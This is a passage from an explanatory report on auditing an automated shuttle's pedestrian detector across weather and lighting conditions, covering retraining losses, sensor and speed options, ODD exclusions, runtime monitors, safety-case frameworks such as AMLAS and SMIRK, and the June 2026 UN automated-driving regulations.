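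They also have to draw a box around every pedestrian in the new images. Gao and colleagues could skip this step because a classifier needs only the name of the object. The 400 test pedestrians in rain at night must stay out of the training set.

### Losses in other conditions

A network that learns a new condition may get worse at the old ones, which researchers call forgetting. *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) measures it for a segmentation network. After plain fine-tuning on rain, the network's mean IoU on the original street images was 58.2%, compared with 70.3% for an offline reference model. After fog, the scores were 49.7% and 68.8%. These gaps remained even after the researchers recalculated the averages that the network uses to scale its internal signals. Pre-training the network with a different method, Barlow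 Twins, raised the score after rain to 65.2%.

Detectors show a similar pattern. *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions* (2022) reports that results for cars, pedestrians and cyclists generally fell after a detector had adapted to fog. When rain followed, results fell further for several methods that learn continuously, but recovered for methods that could retrain until the model stopped improving.

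Retraining a model to fix a weakness does not always reduce its performance elsewhere. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic rain raised a detector's mAP from 60.9% to 64.5% at 100 mm/h, although the rain in the test images was also synthetic. Fine-tuning also helped in clear weather. Gao and colleagues found no loss in overall accuracy, and they tested 19 control groups to check for new confusions. For example, their classifier had mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, so they checked that it could still recognise consommé. They warn that smaller models may forget more, and suggest mixing original images into the new training data or averaging the old and new models' weights.

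A small loss in a common condition can cancel a large gain in a rare one. Lowering the shuttle's miss rate in rain at night from 25% to 10% would mean detecting 60 more of the 400 test pedestrians in that condition. But if the miss rate on dry days rose from 4% to 5%, the detector would miss 60 more of the 6,000 test pedestrians in those conditions. The engineers should also count false alarms on wet nights, since a detector trained to find faint figures in the rain may start to report reflections as people.

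### Another sensor or a lower speed

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, does not need daylight. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) compared a camera-based detector with a lidar-based one. At night, the camera-based detector did worse, while the lidar-based detector's mAP improved by about 3%. In bad weather such as rain, both lost about 6%. Newer systems may do better, but these results suggest that lidar would help the shuttle more with darkness than with rain.

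The shuttle already has a short-range radar, and the risk target is based on the radar failing in one encounter in 1,000. Suppose that half of the camera's misses in rain at night last until it is too late to brake. The camera then fails in 12.5% of encounters instead of the permitted 1%, so the radar must fail in no more than one encounter in 12,500 to give the same protection. Showing this would take about 37,500 independent encounters in the rain without a failure. The engineers could let the shuttle brake on a radar signal alone when it rains, but they would have to check how often it then brakes unnecessarily.

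A simpler response is to slow the shuttle down, which gives the detector more chances to see a person. At 5 m/s, the shuttle must detect a person 5 metres ahead to stop with braking of 3.6 m/s². At 3 m/s, about 2.2 metres is enough. If a person comes into view at 10 metres, slowing from 5 m/s to 3 m/s increases the time before the last chance to brake from one second to 2.6 seconds. At ten images a second, that gives the detector 26 chances instead of 10. The extra chances help with random misses, but much less with persistent ones.

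The single-image miss rate stays at 25% at a lower speed, but the limit may change because the engineers derived it from how often misses persist at 5 m/s. They would need video recorded at 3 m/s to derive a new limit.

An ODD can also allow a condition only below a certain speed. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses software to learn such limits from simulated drives of a self-parking car. Two of the learned rules conflict. In the same light and fog, one puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while the other allows speeds above about 57 km/h if rain stays below a threshold. Engineers need to check learned limits before a vehicle relies on them.

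### Removing the condition from the ODD

Excluding rain at night would remove 400 of the 20,000 test samples, or 2%, though its share of service hours may differ. It wouldn't solve the problem of rain, because the detector also missed 180 of the 1,600 pedestrians in moderate rain by day and at dusk. That is 11.25%, which is above the 10% limit. If the samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 9.8% to 12.9%, so the true rate might just meet the limit, but the engineers can't claim that it does.

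Excluding moderate rain at all hours removes 2,000 samples and leaves a miss rate of 4% on the rest. But the exclusion protects pedestrians only if the shuttle does not operate in moderate rain.

In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) use the example of an automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall to set out what a developer has to show. The truck must measure the snowfall correctly, conclude that it has left its ODD, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop. They had to add the manoeuvre because the standard argument they started from omitted it. A vehicle could have met every claim in that argument even if it recognised the snow and kept driving.

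Stopping does not always make a vehicle safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes a minimal risk condition, in which the vehicle has stopped to reduce the risk of a crash, from a safe state, in which the remaining risk is acceptable. A shuttle that stops in the middle of a dark junction may be in a minimal risk condition but not in a safe state.

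The vehicle also needs time to reach a safe place to stop. If a shower begins when the shuttle is 300 metres from one, it will drive for 100 seconds at 3 m/s in the condition where its detector is weakest. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes forecasting ODD conditions a few steps ahead. The system issues a warning when the probability of leaving the ODD passes one threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. Those warnings are meant for a driver, so on a driverless shuttle they would have to trigger the stopping manoeuvre automatically. A simpler safeguard is to start heading for a safe place to stop while the rain is still light.

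### Monitoring conditions while driving

The vision-language model that labelled the audit images would be a poor rain monitor. Its recall for moderate rain was 61%, so a monitor with the same recall would miss 39% of moderately rainy samples. It would also stop the shuttle needlessly whenever it mistook other conditions for moderate rain. Ünal and colleagues point out that an unnecessary fallback manoeuvre can itself be dangerous in dense traffic. Combining many images of one shower would reduce random errors, but wouldn't help if the model overlooked the whole shower.

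Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on a model that finds runways in images taken during landing:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the permitted approach.
- An out-of-distribution monitor rejects images whose brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
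- An out-of-model-scope monitor compares the network's internal signals with those it produced when it was right during training.

The first two columns of figures are shares of all 2,212 test images. The last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
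| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed about half of the errors, but mostly because they rejected 41% of the images, and the error rate among the accepted images barely fell. The ODD monitor did only slightly better than rejecting images at random, partly because many images outside the permitted approach were easy for the model. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

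They then degraded the images. In the heaviest fog, the out-of-distribution monitor let through errors on only 1.2% of images, but it rejected about 95% of all images. With a medium frosted-glass blur, which may resemble a wet lens, the model failed on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those failures. The ODD monitor could not detect either problem because it checked only position and angles. The shuttle needs a direct measurement of rain and a separate check of the lens.

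### Uncertainty estimates tied to conditions

Many methods estimate a network's uncertainty from its own output. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. If the detector never returns a box for a pedestrian, there may be no results to compare, but an estimate based on rain and lighting is still possible.

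Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to estimate how much confidence to place in a detector under current driving conditions. A hazard analysis identifies the conditions to include, such as fog or low light. Experts give initial probabilities for each link, and simulation data can refine them. While the car drives, its sensors measure the current conditions and the network updates the confidence estimate. The researchers demonstrated this in a driving simulator but did not test whether the detector missed more objects when the estimate was low.

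An audit could supply the miss rate for each condition. On the shuttle, the miss rate at night is 25% in moderate rain and 7% in dry weather. If the sensors indicate a 60% probability of moderate rain and a 40% probability of dry weather, the expected miss rate is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 7% = 17.8%. The expected miss rate passes 10% when the probability of moderate rain is about 17%. The shuttle should therefore respond well before its sensors indicate that rain is more likely than dry weather.

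### Accepting the risk

Suppose rain at night accounts for 2% of the shuttle's 100,000 encounters in a million hours. If the camera fails in 12.5% of these 2,000 encounters and the radar fails in one in 1,000, the result is 0.25 collisions, a quarter of the total the operator will accept. If the radar fails ten times as often in the rain, the figure rises to 2.5 and exceeds that total by itself. Any justification in the safety case for accepting this risk would depend on a radar that no one has tested in rain.

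The shuttle's engineers remove moderate rain from the operational design domain (ODD) at all hours and fit an optical rain sensor. The shuttle heads for a safe stop when rain reaches 2 mm/h, before it becomes moderate at 2.5 mm/h. The engineers also record new training images in moderate rain by day, at dusk and at night, so that they can retrain the detector and may be able to return moderate rain to the ODD later.

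### Repeating the audit

An audit describes one detector, with one set of sensors, in one ODD. After a change, some of the work remains valid.

| Change | Still valid | To repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Test images and condition labels | Miss rates for every slice, the search, and confirmation on new data |
| New camera | Dimensions and boundaries | Recording, label checks, and all tests of the detector |
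| Additional sensor | Camera miss rates, if the camera detector is unchanged | Tests of the sensor in each condition, and the limit for the camera |
| Narrower ODD | Individual results inside the new ODD | Miss rates for slices that included the removed condition, and tests of the monitor |
| Wider ODD | Results for the old conditions | Recording and testing of the new condition and its combinations |

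Experience on the road can also trigger a new audit. Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often a vehicle fails to notice snowfall and how often its minimal risk manoeuvres succeed. If either figure crosses a set threshold, the developer may have to revise its assumptions, narrow the ODD or change the sensors.

The old test set is useful for comparing a retrained detector with its predecessor, but it no longer provides independent evidence once engineers have used it to guide the repair. Suppose they train ten versions that all have a true miss rate of 12% in some condition, and choose the one that does best on the same 200 test pedestrians. If the versions' chance errors were unrelated, the chosen version would typically miss about 8.5% of those pedestrians and appear to meet the limit. The bias is smaller, but still present, if all the versions tend to miss the same people.

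A model can become tuned to a test set even if it never trains on those images, because engineers use the test results to decide what to change. *DriveDreamer-RSI* uses the detector's results on a validation set to choose which scenes and objects to generate in the next round. Gains on that set can therefore overstate how much the detector would improve on other data.

Gao and colleagues tested their repair on new images from the original source and on images from a second source, Google Images. Accuracy rose to about 91% on both, which is good evidence that the repair was not limited to images from one source. The gain was smaller on Google Images, 13.9 percentage points instead of 18.6, mainly because the classifier started from a higher accuracy there.

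The shuttle's engineers need a final test set that comes from new drives and is never used to choose or adjust a model. For rain at night, they need about 200 independent samples. At the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, that means 800 pedestrians from 50 drives. If the detector fails and the engineers study its misses to improve it, those drives become development data, and they need new drives to test the next version.

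Even if every attempt uses new data, a detector can still pass by luck. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The engineers should therefore give the assessor the results of every attempt, including the failures.

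## Writing the findings into a safety case

The hypothetical shuttle's safety case contains the claim that the detector misses at most 10% of pedestrians in every condition within the ODD. The audit disproved this claim, because the detector misses about 25% in moderate rain on lit streets at night. This finding is a defeater, and the engineers have to document a response to it before an assessor can accept the case. Even if the audit had found no weakness, the engineers couldn't have kept the claim as written, because an audit covers only the slices they searched that had enough samples.

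### Answering the defeaters

The engineers removed moderate rain from the ODD, so the claim about the detector no longer has to cover it. The safety case now needs another claim, that the shuttle detects moderate rain in time and reaches a safe place to stop. Tests of the rain sensor and the stopping manoeuvre have to support this claim. If the sensor is unreliable, the original defeater applies again.

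Excluding the rain still doesn't make the claim about the detector true. In dry weather, by day and on lit nights, the detector missed 264 (12%) of the 2,200 pedestrians who were partly or heavily hidden. If the samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 10.7% to 13.4%. If shared drives cut the effective sample size to a quarter, as in the rain at night, the interval widens to 9.5% to 15%. The engineers then can't tell whether the true rate is above the limit.

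Since the operator can't exclude hidden pedestrians from the ODD, the engineers need either more drives to estimate the rate more precisely or another way to protect these pedestrians, such as passing parked cars more slowly. Until then they can't claim that the detector meets the limit in every condition.

Other defeaters concern the evidence or the reasoning:

| Reason for doubt | What it affects | Response | Status |
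|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses 25% in moderate rain at night | Claim | Remove moderate rain from the ODD and monitor it | Answered if the monitor works |
| The detector misses 12% of hidden pedestrians in dry weather | Claim | Record more drives; slow down beside parked cars | Open |
| About 30% of the "moderate rain" labels are wrong | Evidence | Correct the miss rates; check missed pedestrians by hand | Partly answered |
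| The 400 pedestrians in rain at night come from 25 drives | Evidence | Widen the confidence interval | Answered |
| The list of dimensions omitted low sun | Inference from slices to the whole ODD | Add low sun as a sixth dimension | Open for other omissions |
| The 10% limit assumes that one miss in ten persists | Inference from images to encounters | Measure persistence in each condition | Open |

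The engineers should leave open entries in the safety case, where the assessor can see which claims they weaken.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the team retests the detector in the narrower ODD and no slice exceeds the limit. The team could then claim, with 95% confidence, that this version of the detector misses fewer than 10% of pedestrians within 30 metres in every listed slice that has at least 200 independent samples.

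The claim may list fewer slices than a reader expects. With only two rain attributes left, the five dimensions define 575 slices, of which 108 are full combinations. If the remaining 18,000 pedestrians were spread evenly, each full combination would contain about 167, too few to qualify even before the engineers allowed for shared drives. The claim would cover single attributes and most pairs, but not full combinations such as a heavily hidden person in dark clothes at a junction in light rain at dusk.

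A low observed miss rate in a small slice is weak evidence. The next table gives the chance that a slice with a true miss rate of 20%, twice the limit, has an observed rate of 10% or less.

| Independent samples in the slice | Chance that the slice appears to meet the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

A well-supported claim about the detector is only part of the safety case for the shuttle. Khlaaf separates system requirements, which describe what a system should do, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may cause. Moving into the correct lane for a turn is a system requirement for an automated vehicle. A related safety requirement is that the vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². The detector could meet its limit even if the shuttle's brakes were too weak, so the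 safety case also needs evidence about braking, the radar and the route.

### Search results as safety evidence

Gannamaneni and colleagues, who developed the Fraunhofer audit method as part of a German rail project, conclude that their results "can directly contribute" to safety arguments based on an ODD, though their paper doesn't construct one. Their claim is most convincing for the weaknesses they found. A developer who planned to use the tested Cityscapes model could enter its high estimated error on people with dark skin as a defeater straight away. The estimate may be wrong, but the developer would still have to address the doubt it raises.

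The results contribute much less to a claim that a model is safe. The method returns a ranked list of the worst slices, but that claim needs a result for every slice. The search also set no fixed pass threshold for slices, and it left out small pedestrians and combinations of more than two attributes. A developer could change all of these settings and use the same software to fill in a complete table.

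Each limitation that Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge would go in the list of defeaters. The labels may fall short of the minimum quality required, the ODD may omit relevant concepts, and the test data may not cover the area of use. Answering these defeaters requires hand-checked labels, a documented hazard analysis and recordings from the vehicle itself. The word "directly" is therefore too strong for any claim beyond the claim that a weakness may exist.

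### The AMLAS argument, stage by stage

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, gives each part of the audit a place in the safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and provides an argument pattern for each. The arguments are drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks claims into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. The diagram also records assumptions and context, which matters because an argument holds only while its context remains true (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

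The first stage, scoping, assigns the machine-learning component its share of the vehicle's safety requirements. In one example, a detector has to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the vehicle is 50 metres away. The share can be smaller if another component provides a backup. The shuttle's engineers relied on this when they derived the camera's limit from the radar's failure rate of one in 1,000 encounters. The safety case should state that rate as an assumption, because the audit of the camera doesn't test it.

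In the second stage, engineers translate this share into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. For the crossing, Hawkins and colleagues suggest an accuracy of at least 0.93 in finding people and a position error of no more than 5 pixels. The detector also has to perform as required in all expected lighting and for any pose. The robustness requirement needs its own number for each condition. On the shuttle, this is the 10% limit.

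The third stage covers data, which have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevance includes the position of the camera, so results from a public dataset may not apply to a particular vehicle. To illustrate completeness, Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which gives 16,856 combinations. The team has to identify which combinations have no data and explain why these gaps don't undermine the safety of the model.

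The engineers' checks of condition labels also belong in the third stage, under accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists first labelled retinal images by majority vote and then settled their disagreements. The second set of labels lowered the same model's errors by 30%.

AMLAS divides the data into development data, which developers use to build a model; internal test data, which they use to test it; and verification data, which they must not see. The shuttle's 20,000 pedestrians are now internal test data, and the new drives for the final test will supply the verification data.

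The search for weak slices fits the fourth stage of AMLAS, model learning, in which developers compare candidate models on the internal test data. In one AMLAS example, a team notices that a model fails more often in bright sunlight and goes back to collect more images. A development log records such decisions, including changes to thresholds.

The fifth stage, verification, most directly supports testing combinations of conditions, because the evidence has to show "coverage with respect to the dimensions of variability, and combinations thereof". Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data to concentrate on difficult cases within the operating domain, such as fog on a rainy day with ice on the road while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. Ordinary development data would be unlikely to contain this case. The shuttle's final test belongs in this stage, along with a log of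 how the team kept the test data away from developers.

In the sixth stage, deployment, engineers record the errors they expect from the model and design the vehicle to tolerate them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images, so the vehicle uses the majority result from several consecutive images. This helps little when errors persist from one image to the next, so the audit has to include the duration of misses in each condition as well as their rate.

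The sixth stage also requires the vehicle to monitor its assumptions, so the shuttle's rain sensor belongs there. If verification shows that the model breaks a requirement in some condition, Paterson and colleagues have the team revisit the requirements and the data. AMLAS doesn't specify how many pedestrians each slice needs or what miss rate is acceptable, so developers have to justify both numbers and assessors have to judge whether the justification is adequate.

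### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to combine it with standards for the whole system. Under ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, test results can lead to changes in the vehicle. Borg and colleagues outline the process from a draft of the standard. Engineers specify the function, analyse its risks and identify the conditions that could trigger them. Verification then tests the known hazardous scenarios, and validation searches for unknown ones, which are added to the known scenarios when found. If the remaining risk is too high, the engineers modify the function and update its requirements.

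The shuttle's table of slices belongs to verification because the engineers chose its dimensions in advance, while the open-ended search that suggested low sun belongs to validation. At the end of validation, the team has to estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour. A table of known conditions can't provide that estimate, but new drives can provide part of it. If the team drives 300 hours on representative routes without meeting a new hazardous condition, the 95% upper bound on the rate of meeting one is about one per 100 hours, assuming someone would have recognised such a condition.

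ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Gannamaneni and colleagues cite it alongside work on aviation and rail that stresses the need for complete, high-quality data, usually described using an ODD. The shuttle's coverage table and label checks address this need. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is organised around a safety case for the whole product. Under such a standard, the detector's audit is one part of a larger argument that also covers the radar, the brakes and the stopping manoeuvre.

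### SMIRK, a published example

Anyone can download and reuse the complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system. Borg and colleagues believe this safety case was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than AMLAS's creators. The safety case is large even though SMIRK's ODD is minimal.

Borg and colleagues tested both whether the detector found the pedestrian and whether the simulated car braked. They cite earlier research showing that tests of the model alone overlook many safety violations. The shuttle's miss rates by slice have the same limitation. The SMIRK safety case also relies on a run-time check for images unlike those in the training data.

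Borg and colleagues report three lessons that apply to audits by condition. The first is that a simulator is especially poor at supplying images without pedestrians, plausibly because simulated streets contain few of the posters, reflections and oddly shaped bins that a detector could mistake for a person. If so, a low false-alarm rate in simulation would be weak evidence of a low rate on real streets.

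Object detection is also harder to evaluate than it looks, and the SMIRK team needed internal training to do it. On the shuttle, changing how annotators draw boxes around hidden people could be enough to push a slice over the limit, so an assessor needs the scoring rules as well as the scores.

Third, the formula that developers use to choose between models determines how they trade one kind of error against another. Borg and colleagues conclude that the whole team has to agree on these trade-offs. The safety case should also state the formula, so that an assessor can see which errors the developers were willing to accept.

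Borg and colleagues claim to provide sufficient evidence for the machine-learning component in SMIRK, but only for a simulator and a minimal ODD. Another team can reuse the safety case's structure and list of documents, but it has to produce its own evidence for a real street.

### An evidence record for rain at night

The shuttle's engineers write a record for each finding. The version numbers below are made up, like the rest of the example.

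| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The detector missed 100 of 400 pedestrians (25%) in moderate rain on lit streets at night; the limit is 10% |
| ODD | Version 1.0; moderate rain is 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h; lit night means that the sun is more than 6° below the horizon and street lamps are on |
| Model and camera | Detector 1.3, camera type A, confidence cut-off as used on the road |
| Data | Test set 1.0; 20,000 pedestrians up to 30 metres ahead, of any size; 25 drives for this slice |
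| Definition of a miss | No box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the visible part of the pedestrian |
| Slices searched | All 767, with one to five attributes; appendix lists the size and miss rate of each |
| Label quality | "Moderate rain": precision 70%, recall about 61%; "other": precision 95%; 60 checks of each; the 25% is uncorrected |
| Interval | 17.5% to 34.3% at 95% confidence, allowing for shared drives (correlation 0.2) |
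| Confirmation | About 25% again on new drives |
| Cause test | In 400 matched pairs, the detector missed only the person in rain 85 times and only the person on the dry night 13 times; the test does not separate drops on the lens from poor contrast |
| Response | ODD 1.1 excludes moderate rain at all hours; the shuttle heads for a safe stop at 2 mm/h |
| Remaining risk | Undetected rain, sudden heavy showers, and a radar that no one has tested in rain |
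| Reviewer | Safety engineer outside the detector team; name, date, objections and decision |
| Reopen if | The detector, camera, rain sensor or ODD changes |

The engineers can roughly estimate the first of the remaining risks. Without the exclusion, they would expect 0.25 collisions in rain at night per million hours, or 2.5 if the radar failed ten times as often in the rain. If the rain sensor fails to stop the service in 5% of encounters in those conditions, these figures fall to 0.0125 and 0.125. The higher figure is an eighth of the one collision the operator will accept. Moderate rain by day and at dusk would add to the risk.

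In the next tests, the engineers have to measure how often the rain sensor fails and how well the radar works in rain, because the calculation uses assumed figures for both.

### What an assessor can check

An assessor should be able to trace the 25% miss rate back to the requirement it violates and forward to the change in the ODD. Skoglund and colleagues developed criteria for a well-managed ODD, partly from discussions with assessment experts. Drawing on ISO 26262, they call for each requirement to have a unique identifier, a status, a criticality level and an owner. Every change needs a reason, an approval and an analysis of its effects. When the shuttle's ODD changes from version 1.0 to 1.1, someone therefore has to check every claim that refers to the old version.

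The record should give numerical boundaries because the same name can refer to different ranges. "Moderate rain" ends at 7.6 mm/h in the British taxonomy but at 7.7 mm/h in the ODD that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance wrote for a self-parking car. This difference is tiny, but an assessor could spot it only from the numbers.

Hawkins and colleagues base the necessary degree of independence on how critical the model is. Separate data may be enough for a less critical model, while a more critical one may need verification engineers from another team or organisation. Lee and colleagues propose a process, mainly for generative AI, in which a government body or accredited third party checks that the safety case is complete and the evidence authentic, and assesses whether the safety controls remain effective over time.

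Assessors also need a reason to trust the software behind the results. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a simulator might need its own approval process, similar to tool qualification for aviation software. The same reasoning applies to the program that matches boxes, the model that labels rain and the software that searches the slices. A mistake in the matching program could record misses as detections throughout the table.

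The engineers can test the search by planting weaknesses in a copy of the results table. They pick a slice at random, change a fifth of its detections to misses, and run the search to see whether it flags the slice. After repeating this for 50 slices of different sizes, they can tell the assessor how often the search finds a weakness of that severity. This gives much more weight to a search that finds no weaknesses in the real results. Planting weaknesses doesn't test the labels, so the assessor should also relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels.

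The assessor needs the table of samples, the scoring code, the software versions and the search settings to reproduce the audit. A second run should give the same 767 miss rates. The developer should also hand over the results of every failed version, discarded slices, and groups of errors that nobody could explain.

Some researchers want to express confidence in a safety argument as a number. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance note that an earlier safety case for automated parking had no quantitative way to judge how far to trust its claims. Their Bayesian network covers driving conditions as well as uncertainty about the data, the model's robustness and the adequacy of testing, so it could show which missing test would raise confidence most. An assessor should ask how much the result changes when the experts' initial probabilities change.

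### Confirmation bias

A team writing a safety case knows in advance which conclusion it wants, so its audit is exposed to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The shuttle's engineers choose the dimensions and decide when to stop searching. They could in good faith dismiss an inconvenient slice because its labels are poor, yet accept a reassuring slice with equally poor labels. An assessor who sees a table with hundreds of satisfactory miss rates may then conclude that the search was thorough.

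The engineers can remove some of this freedom by fixing the limit, the boundaries and the rules for discarding slices before anyone sees the results. They can also apply the same label checks to slices that pass as to slices that fail. Neither measure helps with a dangerous condition that they never listed.

AMLAS addresses that problem by having the people who collect verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Hawkins and colleagues say this takes a different mindset from building the model. On the shuttle, an outside reviewer could add their own dimensions and choose the streets and hours for the final drives. Keeping a list of defeaters also makes recording reasons for doubt a normal part of the work.

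These measures reduce the bias but do not remove it. An outside reviewer who starts from the same taxonomy may overlook the same conditions, and a team could fill its list with trivial defeaters. To check for remaining bias, an assessor can look at what the audit changed. After the shuttle's audit, the operator could no longer run the service in moderate rain, and the claim about hidden pedestrians remained open. These results would be unlikely if the engineers had looked only for favorable evidence.

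## What regulators ask for

Regulators can use the hypothetical shuttle's evidence record for rain at night only if their rules allow them to ask for it. Road-vehicle rules mostly concern the whole vehicle. A manufacturer has to show that its automated driving system (ADS) is acceptably safe throughout its operational design domain (ODD), and it decides how much of the safety argument depends on one detector's miss rates. Aviation guidance comes closest to requiring evidence about the model itself.

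| Regime | Legal status | Does it require a perception model's results by condition? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Countries have to write it into their own law | No; it requires a safety case for the whole system |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding in countries that apply it, probably from early 2027 | No; it requires a safety case for the whole system |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force; amended in March 2026 | No, but it names heavy rain and low sun as critical conditions |
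| China's GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory for new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 | Its known duties concern the whole system |
| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024; full scheme planned for late 2027 | No; the vehicle has to drive safely and legally |
| United States | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | No, but the regulator can investigate a single condition |
| European aviation | Guidance, with rules in preparation | Largely, because the model has an ODD of its own |
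| European rail | General law on risk assessment | No |

### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, adopted Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) on 24 June 2026. They impose largely the same duties but belong to different treaties, as the law firm Bennett Jones explains on Mondaq. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement for places where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. An approval in one counts in the others. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China.

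The first two columns of the next table draw on Bennett Jones and on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The last column is an inference about where an audit could help.

| Subject | Duty on the manufacturer | Possible use of an audit by condition |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Define the conditions in which the ADS works and validate it across them | Numerical boundaries and a list of untested combinations |
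| Safety case | Show that the ADS performs the whole driving task without unreasonable risk | Miss rates by slice, with the open defeaters |
| Test environments | Combine simulation, track tests and real roads | A comparison of simulated and recorded results |
| Safety management system | Maintain audited processes for the whole life of the ADS, including suppliers' work | Records of label checks, search settings and failed versions |
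| In-service monitoring | Report serious events, and submit safety data every year | New misses sorted by condition |

The rules set few numerical limits. In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Amendments that GlobalAutoRegs lists for May 2026 set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in one table and require images to be recorded from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, but neither number concerns how well a model detects people. The shuttle's 10% limit would therefore be the manufacturer's own, and an assessor would have to judge how the engineers derived it.

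#### Safer than a human, but in which conditions?

An ADS has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This wording leaves open whether the comparison applies in each condition or only overall. In a made-up example, human drivers cause one collision per million hours in ordinary conditions and four in rain at night, which accounts for 2% of driving time. An ADS causes 0.5 in ordinary conditions and 10 in rain at night. Its overall rate is 0.69, about a third lower than the human rate of 1.06, but its rate in rain at night is two and a half times the human rate.

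Manufacturers may choose how to determine and apply the benchmark but should explain their method, according to the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. No single approach is considered better in advance. An authority could still ask for the comparison by condition. The manufacturer would then need human collision rates for conditions such as rain at night, as well as its own results, and reliable rates for such narrow conditions may be hard to find.

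#### Simulation and monitoring

Manufacturers must also show that their test environments are credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to GTR 26 dated 10 June 2026 adds a requirement to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For a perception model, one obvious limitation is that synthetic images can understate a weakness, as they did for the orange minivans in the PromptAttack experiment. An authority could reasonably ask the shuttle's engineers for miss rates on both simulated and recorded data for the same slices.

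Once a vehicle is on the road, its manufacturer must report events that include collisions and operation outside the ODD. The shuttle's ODD now excludes moderate rain, so driving in it would be a reportable event. However, if the rain sensor fails to detect the rain, the shuttle's log will not show that it left its ODD. The operator would have to compare the shuttle's journeys with weather radar to find these cases.

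Near misses can give earlier warning than collisions. For the drafting group's October 2026 session, the European Commission tested two indicators on SHRP2, a set of recordings of human drivers that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A vehicle can't calculate such indicators for a vehicle or pedestrian it hasn't detected, so the operator needs a second sensor or a later review of the video to find near misses caused by these perception failures.

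The UN framework also assumes that an ADS won't learn while it drives. A WP.29 paper on artificial intelligence, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs to be verified, validated and assessed again before a controlled software update. The paper doesn't mention slices, but an authority could cite it when asking for the shuttle's full table again after retraining.

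### When the UN rules take effect

Press reports of when the rules enter into force are misleading because they do not fit the two treaties well. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that this would happen in about a month. Bennett Jones also gives one month, counted from the formal notification of countries.

GTR 26 has existed since 24 June 2026, but it binds manufacturers only where national law adopts it, so it has no single start date for them. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that a global technical regulation is formally established once WP.29 votes to endorse it. Each country should then begin to adopt all or part of it, and a country that can't must tell WP.29 why in writing.

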